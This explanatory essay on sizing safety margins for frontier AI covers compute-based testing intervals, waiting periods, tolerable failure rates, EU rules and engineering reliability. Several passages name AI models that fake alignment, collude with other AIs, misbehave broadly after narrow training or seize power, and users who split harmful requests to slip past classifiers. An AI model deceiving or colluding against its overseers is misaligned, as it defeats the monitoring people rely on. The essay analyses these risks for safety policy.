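The older approach had become hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If a company is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold, it can't show that the model is a factor of six below it.

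### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The other two leading American developers also began with figures for effective compute. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic had also used a sixfold figure, but for its buffer rather than the interval between tests. Under Anthropic's estimate for post-training enhancements, a sixfold interval requires a buffer of about eightfold, before any allowance for the elicitation gap.

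Google DeepMind's 2025 revision has no such figures. The company sets an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. It may test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. This follows the logic of the growth rule and allows for a change in G, but without published numbers, outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

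OpenAI planned the shortest interval in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. The 2025 version ties testing mainly to deployment. OpenAI assesses each new frontier model it plans to release, as well as updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

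### A buffer between tests or a test of each final model

All three companies have moved from fixed compute intervals towards judgments about particular models. A developer who tests every finished model before anyone uses it doesn't have to predict how far training will go. These tests are also more accurate, because a half-trained model hasn't had all its fine-tuning and may look weaker than the finished one. Staff can do one thorough assessment instead of several hurried ones.

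The argument for a buffer is that some dangers arise before release. Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished the risks of using a model from those of merely possessing one, since someone could steal it or it could act harmfully during internal use. A final test comes too late to prevent theft during training. If the model fails that test, the developer also has to hold back an expensive finished model, which creates pressure to interpret a doubtful result favourably.

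Testing the final model doesn't remove the need for a margin either, because people keep finding better ways to use the model after the test. If post-training enhancements give threefold growth a year, a model that the developer withdraws after six months needs a buffer of 1.7 times the elicitation gap. The developer can't withdraw a stolen model or one with public weights, and after two years such a model would need a buffer of 9 times the gap. The 2024 policy therefore included some headroom in case someone steals or fine-tunes the model in the months after testing.

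A thorough final test and a modest buffer are the better choice for harms that can come only from public access, such as ordinary users requesting dangerous instructions. Tests during training are necessary to cover the risks from theft and from a developer's own use of the model in research, because those risks begin before the final model exists.

### How reliable is the scale?

With a compute trigger, unlike a calendar, the developer doesn't need to know G. If growth speeds up, the model reaches the fourfold mark sooner and is tested sooner. But this works only if the developer can measure effective compute.

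In 2023 Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. Loss is low when a model assigns high probability to the text that comes next. The developer plots loss against training computation for models built with one method, then uses that curve to convert a new model's loss into effective compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.1 (an invented figure). A fourfold increase then lowers it by 0.060 and a sixfold increase by 0.078. An error of 0.018 in the measurement or the curve would use up the difference between Anthropic's fourfold interval and its sixfold buffer.

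Recent data cast doubt on extrapolating such curves. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A margin in loss that would have lasted a year at the old rate would last about seven weeks at the new one.

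Taken literally, a sevenfold faster fall means raising the yearly growth in effective compute to the seventh power. Threefold growth would become about 2,200-fold, which suggests that the earlier trend was a poor baseline. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the old slope was unusually low, and the underlying pace of research changed much less than the ratio implies. This is plausible, but a backlog of improvements that arrives all at once uses up the safety margin just as quickly as a lasting acceleration.

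Loss also does not measure all capability growth. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its measured distance from a limit on loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The other measurements would have to cover the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds.

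Broader capability tests do cover it, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Test results therefore become less certain just as developers need them more often.

Raw computation is easier to count than effective compute, but it is a worse guide to capability. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. California's SB 53 uses the same figure in its definition of a frontier model.

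A limit set in raw operations therefore loosens over time. At Ho and colleagues' rate, 10²⁶ operations achieve after one year what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ at the start, and after two years, 3.6 × 10²⁷. A sixfold margin below a fixed limit would disappear in a year even if developers never used more computation. To keep the same margin, whoever sets the limit would have to lower it sixfold every year, or by whatever the rate of algorithmic progress turns out to be. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so counting it can help identify who is able to build a frontier model, but not how close a particular model is to a capability threshold.

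### Waiting periods

A developer can also set a margin in time, which requires no scale of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment that it may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

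Research continues with the previous model during the wait, so at G = 35 effective compute would still grow by a factor of 1.15 in 14 days, 1.8 in 60 and 2.4 in 90. The new model can't raise G during the wait, and testers can examine it before it affects the next one. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for a full round of testing and the decision that followed. By that standard, 14 days is too short, and 60 days would leave about a month to act on the results.

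Critics doubt that waits of this length would slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on the forecasting model, but the reasoning applies whenever successive models are close in ability. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days plainly inadequate and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off, which would make the waits total 84 days.

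Amodei argues in his defence that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not far enough along. The postponement helps preserve the margin by delaying the capability growth that the next training run would bring and by giving staff time to strengthen the safeguards so that they can withstand more capable models. The company says the extra time has already helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

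## Who decides how much risk a margin may leave?

Every method for sizing a margin requires someone to first choose a failure probability, ε. In the running example, normally distributed errors require a margin of 1.2 for an ε of 1 in 100 and 2.4 for one in a million. No calibration set can show which ε is right. The choice depends on how bad a failure would be, what people lose when the system refuses, and who has the authority to weigh the two. Engineers and regulators usually choose ε by copying the risk of accepted practice, minimising expected total loss, or fixing a limit through a public decision.

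### Copying accepted practice

American highway engineers took the average reliability of older bridges, a reliability index (β) of 3.5, as the target for new ones. This meant they didn't have to put a price on a life or agree on a target from first principles. But it assumes that people accepted the old risk, although few drivers knew what it was.

AI developers in the European Union can do something similar. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the EU's code of practice, describes how a developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference can be any model released before 10 July 2025, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies for lighter testing if it creates no new risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant capability tests and has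 no other change that would materially raise the risk.

The comparison can't determine ε for a model more capable than its predecessors, the case where developers most need an answer. A reference model from before that date also doesn't need to have passed a full assessment, so a record without incidents may be the main evidence that it is safe.

### Minimising total cost

A developer can instead compare the harm that a wider margin prevents with the value of the answers it blocks. Suppose each answer is worth €1 to the user, and an answer that exceeds the limit does €1,000 of harm. An answer is then worth allowing only if its chance of exceeding the limit is below 1 in 1,000. Total cost is lowest when the developer puts the cut-off exactly there, so at the cut-off:

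ε = value of an answer / harm from a failure

The table shows the resulting margins for normal errors, and for the power-law tail that fitted the same calibration data.

| Harm from one failure | ε at the cut-off | Margin, normal errors | Margin, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| €1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| €10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| €1 million | 1 in a million | 2.4 | 12.5 |

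If a failure does €1 million of harm instead of €1,000, the margin for normally distributed errors has to grow from 1.5 to 2.4. A developer who kept it at 1.5 would allow answers with an expected harm of €1,000 for a benefit of €1. With the power-law tail, the margin for the most serious failure exceeds the limit of 10, so the cheapest policy is to block everything.

ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, applies the same reasoning to buildings. Its 2015 edition gives yearly targets for β that rise with the consequences of failure and fall as extra safety becomes more expensive:

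| Cost of extra safety | Lower consequences | Medium consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Medium | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

A β of 3.1 means a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 1,000, and 4.7 means about 1 in 770,000. The American targets cover 50 years or more, so their values are not directly comparable with these. ISO 2394 also sets minimum values based on what a society can afford to spend to save a life. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, whose model code has the same targets, recommends a full cost-benefit analysis when the consequences of failure would be extreme, and warns that it may be better not to build.

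### What caution costs

To use this method, developers have to measure the cost of excess caution. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 per 10,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. If each extra refusal cost €1, then ignoring computing costs, the classifiers would be worthwhile if they prevented more than €38 of expected harm per 10,000 conversations.

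Fable 5's much wider margin cost more because its safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch, or up to 500 in 10,000. Some of those triggers were correct, and users whose questions go to a weaker model still get an answer, so €500 would overstate the loss. But Anthropic evidently thought preventing the harm was worth many more interruptions than before.

Caution can also cost more than it saves, as it did in the simulated drug factory that Wang and colleagues studied.

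A refusal rate counts a blocked joke the same as a blocked question from a vaccine researcher. If the researcher's answer is worth €1,000 and a failure would do €1 million of harm, ε rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 and the margin falls from 2.4 to 1.5. This is one argument for trusted access programmes, which place fewer restrictions on vetted users. Vetted users are also less likely to intend harm. But according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, companies' evaluations cover these programmes less consistently than standard releases.

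The choice of ε also depends on whose costs count. Suppose a failure does €1 million of harm, but the developer expects to pay only €10,000 in compensation and lost business. The developer's own costs are lowest at an ε of 1 in 10,000, with a margin of 1.9. An answer at that cut-off does €100 of expected harm for €1 of benefit, and other people bear nearly all of the harm. The developer also earns only part of what an answer is worth to the user, which favours a smaller ε. For a catastrophe, the harm the developer doesn't pay for is likely to have a much larger effect on its choice, because the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

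### Limits fixed by public decision

A government can remove this conflict of interest by setting the limit itself. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) holds that an industrial activity should expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 10,000. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable, and between the two it expects operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In 2001 it also proposed treating the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

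OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, uses a similar figure for severity. Its severe risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Unlike HSE, OpenAI does not set a maximum probability for such an incident.

METR's template gives, as one example of a tolerance a company might adopt, at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is 500 times HSE's figure for an accident with 50 deaths. The events differ, and damage to critical infrastructure can be minor, but the gap shows how little agreement there is about how much risk to tolerate.

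A yearly limit still has to become an ε for individual outputs. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million borderline requests a year, and one in 10,000 of the answers that exceed the limit leads to a disaster. Treat every request as if it were at the cut-off, which is the cautious assumption:

1. A 10% yearly chance of disaster allows about 1,000 answers above the limit.
2. Spread over 10 million requests, that is an ε of 1 in 10,000. For normal errors, the margin is 1.9.
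3. A yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 allows only two such answers, so ε is 1 in 5 million and the margin is 2.5.

The share of harmful answers that lead to disaster is the least certain number here. If it were one in 1,000, ε would have to be ten times smaller in both cases.

Governments have also intervened without setting a general limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. Such an order overrides the developer's judgment about one model but doesn't set ε for the next one.

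### The EU code of practice

The European Union's rules for AI include a safety margin but leave its size to developers. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks (risks of large-scale harm) of their most advanced general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. It always covers four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

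Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code defines measurable tiers for each of these risks, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

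- the sources of risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as tests that draw out too little of the model's ability, or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which people may circumvent, disable or subvert

In the rule for buffers, capability gains correspond to the growth term and weak elicitation to the elicitation gap. A company can measure how accurate its past assessments were, which is a form of calibration. For example, OpenAI's simulated deployments once underestimated a kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. To cover an error of that size, a company that tolerates a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need a forecast below 1 in 21,000.

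Samwald and colleagues do not specify a margin size, a formula or a tolerable ε. Measure 3.4 also lets companies describe the probability and severity of harm in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A numerical margin cannot be subtracted from these words, though a company could treat every moderate risk as critical. The introductory principles give only general guidance. They invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are inadequate, but also encourage companies to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

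Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify that finding in a report to the European Commission's AI Office before release. The report must detail the company's margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The public may see much less. Under METR's template, the company publishes summaries that always describe the results and safeguards in general terms but need not include the margins.

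### Legal force and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The AI Act also binds companies that don't sign, and they must show compliance in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a signatory's margin too small.

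The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

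The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked additional questions of companies whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

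These powers let the Commission make the final decision on whether a risk is acceptable, but it has to judge each company's margin against that company's own criteria. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions.

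### METR's example procedure

METR's template shows how a company could require a margin. The company runs quick tests at set points, including every doubling of effective compute, and a full assessment before release. It compares the results with its capability tiers. In the cyberattack example, a model reaches the tier when it can solve half of the challenges that take a median human expert eight hours.

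The company then sets a margin for each risk, based on the three kinds of uncertainty in the Code. For example, METR says the company should count the chance that users will reword a harmful request to look harmless or split it into harmless parts, perhaps across several models, and the chance that monitoring will catch a malicious user only after the damage is done. If the company can't find a qualified outside evaluator despite an early search, it must treat its assessment as more uncertain and widen the margin.

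For biological and chemical weapons, the template reverses the burden of proof. Several developers had already applied stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models were dangerous. If a new model scores about as well as those models on the same kinds of test, it counts as having reached the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

The template has no formula for the margin, but a measurable tier makes one possible. Suppose the length of task a model can do doubles every four months, so that it will grow 2.8-fold before the next full assessment in six months, and that better tools could extend it by another half. The company would then have to raise the alarm at 8 hours / (2.8 × 1.5), or about 1.9 hours. Both growth figures are invented, but a company could estimate them from its own records, and an outsider could check the arithmetic.

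The template also assigns responsibility for these decisions, as Measure 8.1 of the Code requires. The heads of research or products own the risk, a chief risk officer or similar manager monitors it, internal auditors check the process, and a board committee or independent body oversees it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says Measure 8.1 needs clarification more than any other measure in its group. In practice, the chain of authority can be weak. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

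In the November 2025 update, METR wrote that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's framework is also the public summary of the document that the Code requires. On accepting risk, OpenAI writes only that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins". Its one example is that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. It also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". These are sensible precautions, but an outsider can't work out from them how far below a threshold a model has to be.

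Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish a size in their current policies either. All three companies may have given the AI Office more detail in confidence.

Some companies have also made their commitments depend on what competitors do, so the risk a margin may leave depends partly on the least cautious competitor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently, and that Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause with a conditional one.

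### The dispute over numerical limits

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wants developers to commit to numerical thresholds. In its July 2026 index, it asks Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, the highest grade of nine companies, but found that thresholds across the industry are rarely quantitative. As a result, the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. GovAI similarly complains that companies assess biological risk with such different methods, baselines and formats that regulators struggle to compare their results.

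The case against numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough to apply them. METR warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer for a similar reason. A numerical limit could also create false confidence. In the chatbot example, a company could meet a limit of 10% a year on paper by assuming that a smaller share of harmful answers leads to disaster.

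This objection is strong against publishing a precise estimate of the risk, but weaker against publishing a tolerance. A company can state that it accepts at most a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an incident that kills 50 people without knowing the actual chance. People then know how much risk the company is willing to impose on them, and uncertainty about the actual chance becomes a reason for a wider margin. Without a stated tolerance, a company can adjust both its estimate and its idea of acceptable risk after seeing the test results.

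A tolerance alone would still leave companies too much freedom, because the margin for very rare failures depends heavily on the assumed tail of the distribution. A company that publishes its tolerance ε but not its tail assumption leaves out the more important choice. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The AI Office could then see when two companies reach different margins from similar evidence, though it would still have to decide which margin to accept.

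## Can a margin cover failures that nobody has modelled?

A tolerance and a tail assumption address uncertainty about how often a known kind of failure occurs. If a cost model sometimes underrates dangerous chemistry answers, the developer can collect more chemistry cases or widen the margin. But if the developer doesn't know that a kind of failure exists, the calibration set contains no record of it, and the measured errors can't be used to estimate how wide the margin should be. Similarly, engineers made the Tacoma Narrows Bridge strong enough to withstand the steady push of the wind, but it failed by twisting, which they had not modelled.

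### A failure that bypasses the margin

Suppose an AI agent sends emails for a company, and a cost model scores the text of each one. As in the earlier example of a search, true costs range evenly from 0 to 20, the limit is 10, and the predictor's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent also addresses 1 email in 1,000 to the wrong person, regardless of the text. Nobody has thought of this failure, so the cost model ignores the address. The failures per million emails sent are:

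| Margin | Share of emails allowed | Text over the limit | Wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 470 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 42.5% | 22 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 25% | practically 0 | 1,000 |

Doubling the margin from 1 to 2 removes almost all the harmful text but doesn't change the share of emails that go to the wrong person. With a margin of 5, the agent would misdirect 44% fewer emails in total, but only because it would send 44% fewer, and blocking the same number at random would reduce misdirected emails just as much.

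A wide margin helps with an unforeseen failure only if the failure acts through the quantity that the margin limits. Doorn and Hansson defend safety factors as protection against dangers of unknown probability. Their argument is convincing for a beam, because rust, a bad weld and an unexpected machine each reduce its strength or add to its load. The misdirected emails have no such connection to the cost score. A margin of 3 would stop them only by luck, for example if they all had predicted costs between 7 and 9.

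A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs may miss such failures too. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a neural network learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the known kinds in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it just like a familiar one, and the detector will not flag it. In the example, if every training email went to the right person, the task did not require the network to learn anything about addresses. Engineers can leave some known kinds of input out of training and count how many the detector catches, but the result is valid only if those inputs resemble future unfamiliar ones, which nobody can test before deployment.

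According to the National Academies, how to estimate the number of kinds of object missing from the training data is an open question. A related statistical rule, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If testers record 200 failures and 12 kinds occurred only once, the next failure has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind. The rule doesn't estimate how severe that failure would be, and it covers only failures that testers can recognise under the conditions they have tried.

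### The dispute over borrowing from engineering

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He said that people worried about existential risk had rejected those practices wholesale, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" such a clever group had ever made. In 2022 he called for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for various areas of use. Such a document would supply the ε that every method of sizing a margin needs.

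Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026). Byrnes had worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the sun's outer atmosphere. On his account, margins work because engineers already know a great deal:

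- They know what a device must do. A sensor, for example, must report a certain quantity at fixed intervals, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift.
- They know where it will operate, including the temperatures, vibrations, loads and attackers it will meet.
- They know how it works, and have models that predict the performance of the whole from the tolerances of the parts.

The models include the chance that parts will fail, and engineers use this to work out which margins, backups and inspections the device needs. They then design tests to produce many measurements instead of only a pass or fail, because a measurement that differs from the model's prediction may reveal something the model leaves out. An AI developer who records only whether each output passed a check loses most of this kind of information.

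Byrnes argues that none of this knowledge exists for an AGI that founds and runs a company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An autonomous AGI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of. It might also operate in a world very different from today's and make decisions too quickly for people to check.

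Byrnes still thinks AGI needs engineering of this standard. AGI systems will have to behave well the first time they have a chance to seize power irreversibly, just as the solar instrument had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona. He considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum, but admits he does not know how to apply them to AGI. He expects a useful specification would have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions.

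### Specifying what an AI must not do

Byrnes rejects the objection that developers need only specify what the AI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that a capable AGI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it followed to the letter. If it instead followed their spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions, and nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey either.

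Readers who replied to Byrnes's post defended partial specifications. One pointed out that the law describes much of what people and companies may not do, although courts have to settle the cases it leaves unclear. Another recommended the accident-prevention methods of the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which designers specify the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, designers treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a condition to prevent. This requires less knowledge than a full specification, but someone still has to identify the hazard in advance.

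AI companies do write long specifications. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must also use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address, which concedes part of Byrnes's point. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut most of the detailed rules on style, and quotes the company's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the revision was not a retreat from written specifications. But a specification helps to size a margin only if someone also does the other half of what Achiam proposed, which is to measure how often the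 model departs from the specification and decide how often is acceptable.

### Reliability on narrow tasks

Another reader accepted that engineering cannot yet handle an autonomous AGI, but argued for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a single language model response resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Safer cars are worth having even though vehicle engineering does not solve every problem that cars cause.

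Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. That is better than nothing, but a car that works 99.99% of the time on the track might work 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain. This problem, distribution shift, affects even a single car. When conditions in use differ systematically from test conditions, engineers can extrapolate only if they understand the system well enough. Byrnes accepted that language models can be made reliable in a specific situation, but they sometimes go badly wrong in strange ones. He noted that nobody had yet built one that could not be jailbroken.

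Byrnes argues that gradual progress does not remove the problem. If people feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, a safe test at a tenth of its yield would not show that the full weapon was safe. A capability buffer has the same weakness if a new kind of danger appears only above a certain level of capability.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) support Byrnes's emphasis on understanding. They hold that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence, and that engineers must thoroughly understand a system's internal design and operation.

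The two sides are partly discussing different systems. A classifier that screens chatbot requests has a fairly clear task, and its developer can sample the traffic it will meet, although nobody fully understands how it works. Anthropic's classifiers greatly reduced the success of jailbreaks under those conditions, so making a system reliable at a narrow task is worthwhile. That result is poor evidence about an agent that will work for months on tasks nobody has tested, and Byrnes has the better argument about such agents.

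Troynikov, another reader, suggested applying reliability engineering to the physical resources that any AI needs. Nobody can predict everything an AGI might do, but engineers can build a reliable switch that cuts power to its data centre. The switch would work against failures nobody had modelled, as long as someone noticed the danger in time and the AI was not also running elsewhere.

### Redundancy and shared causes

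Redundancy can also protect against an unknown failure. As Dennis Mertz explained in ASPIRE, a bridge deck passes load from a weakening girder to its neighbours, so the whole bridge is safer than any single member. This holds whether the girder weakened because of corrosion, a faulty weld or something nobody anticipated. But the girder must give way gradually, and the deck must be able to carry the load across. Engineers have plenty of data on when single members fail but little on when whole bridges do, so they calibrated the design code to members and treated the extra safety as a bonus.

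Redundancy helps to the extent that the parts fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. But a single cause, such as a new way of disguising requests, could disable all three at once. In the table below, each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100 overall, and only the share of its failures due to the common cause changes.

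| Share of failures from the common cause | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the system fails about 1,000 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce the failure rate, but adding one that failed 1 time in 10 for unrelated reasons would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000. A mediocre safeguard of a different kind can therefore reduce failures more than a good one of the same kind.

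Testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal the common cause. In the 10% row, testing all three together on 1,000 cases would have a 63% chance of showing at least one joint failure, if the common cause occurs as often in the tests as in use. If the common cause is absent from the tests, as a new jailbreak would be, the safeguards will look independent.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

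Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether techniques for making AI systems safe share the conditions under which they fail. They considered seven such conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting weaker models.
- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
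- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training generalises in dangerous ways to new situations.

They then judged which of these conditions could defeat each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
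|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts inside the model | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
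| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit how companies already train models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. Combining them therefore protects much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but companies may not use them because both would be expensive or produce less capable systems. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. It is also the condition closest to Byrnes's objection, since it concerns behaviour in situations that training didn't cover.

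Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both clearly fail. But under most of the other conditions only one of them works, so a second condition could make that one fail too. For example, representation engineering fails under early deception and debate fails under collusion, and models that deceive their developers might well collude too.

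These are tentative judgments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory. Their table lists iterated amplification as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring and safety tests, which could add more independent layers. Techniques may also share failure conditions that nobody has identified, although this too is less likely when they work in very different ways.

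### What machine learning needs for safety-critical use

The National Academies committee's report describes the field at the end of 2024 and focuses on physical systems such as self-driving cars, medical robots and the power grid rather than chatbots. It compares an image classifier that was wrong 3% of the time on a standard test with the error rate of one in a billion that safety-critical systems commonly require. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is rough, because one misread image seldom causes an accident, but the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot reach the required error rate on their own.

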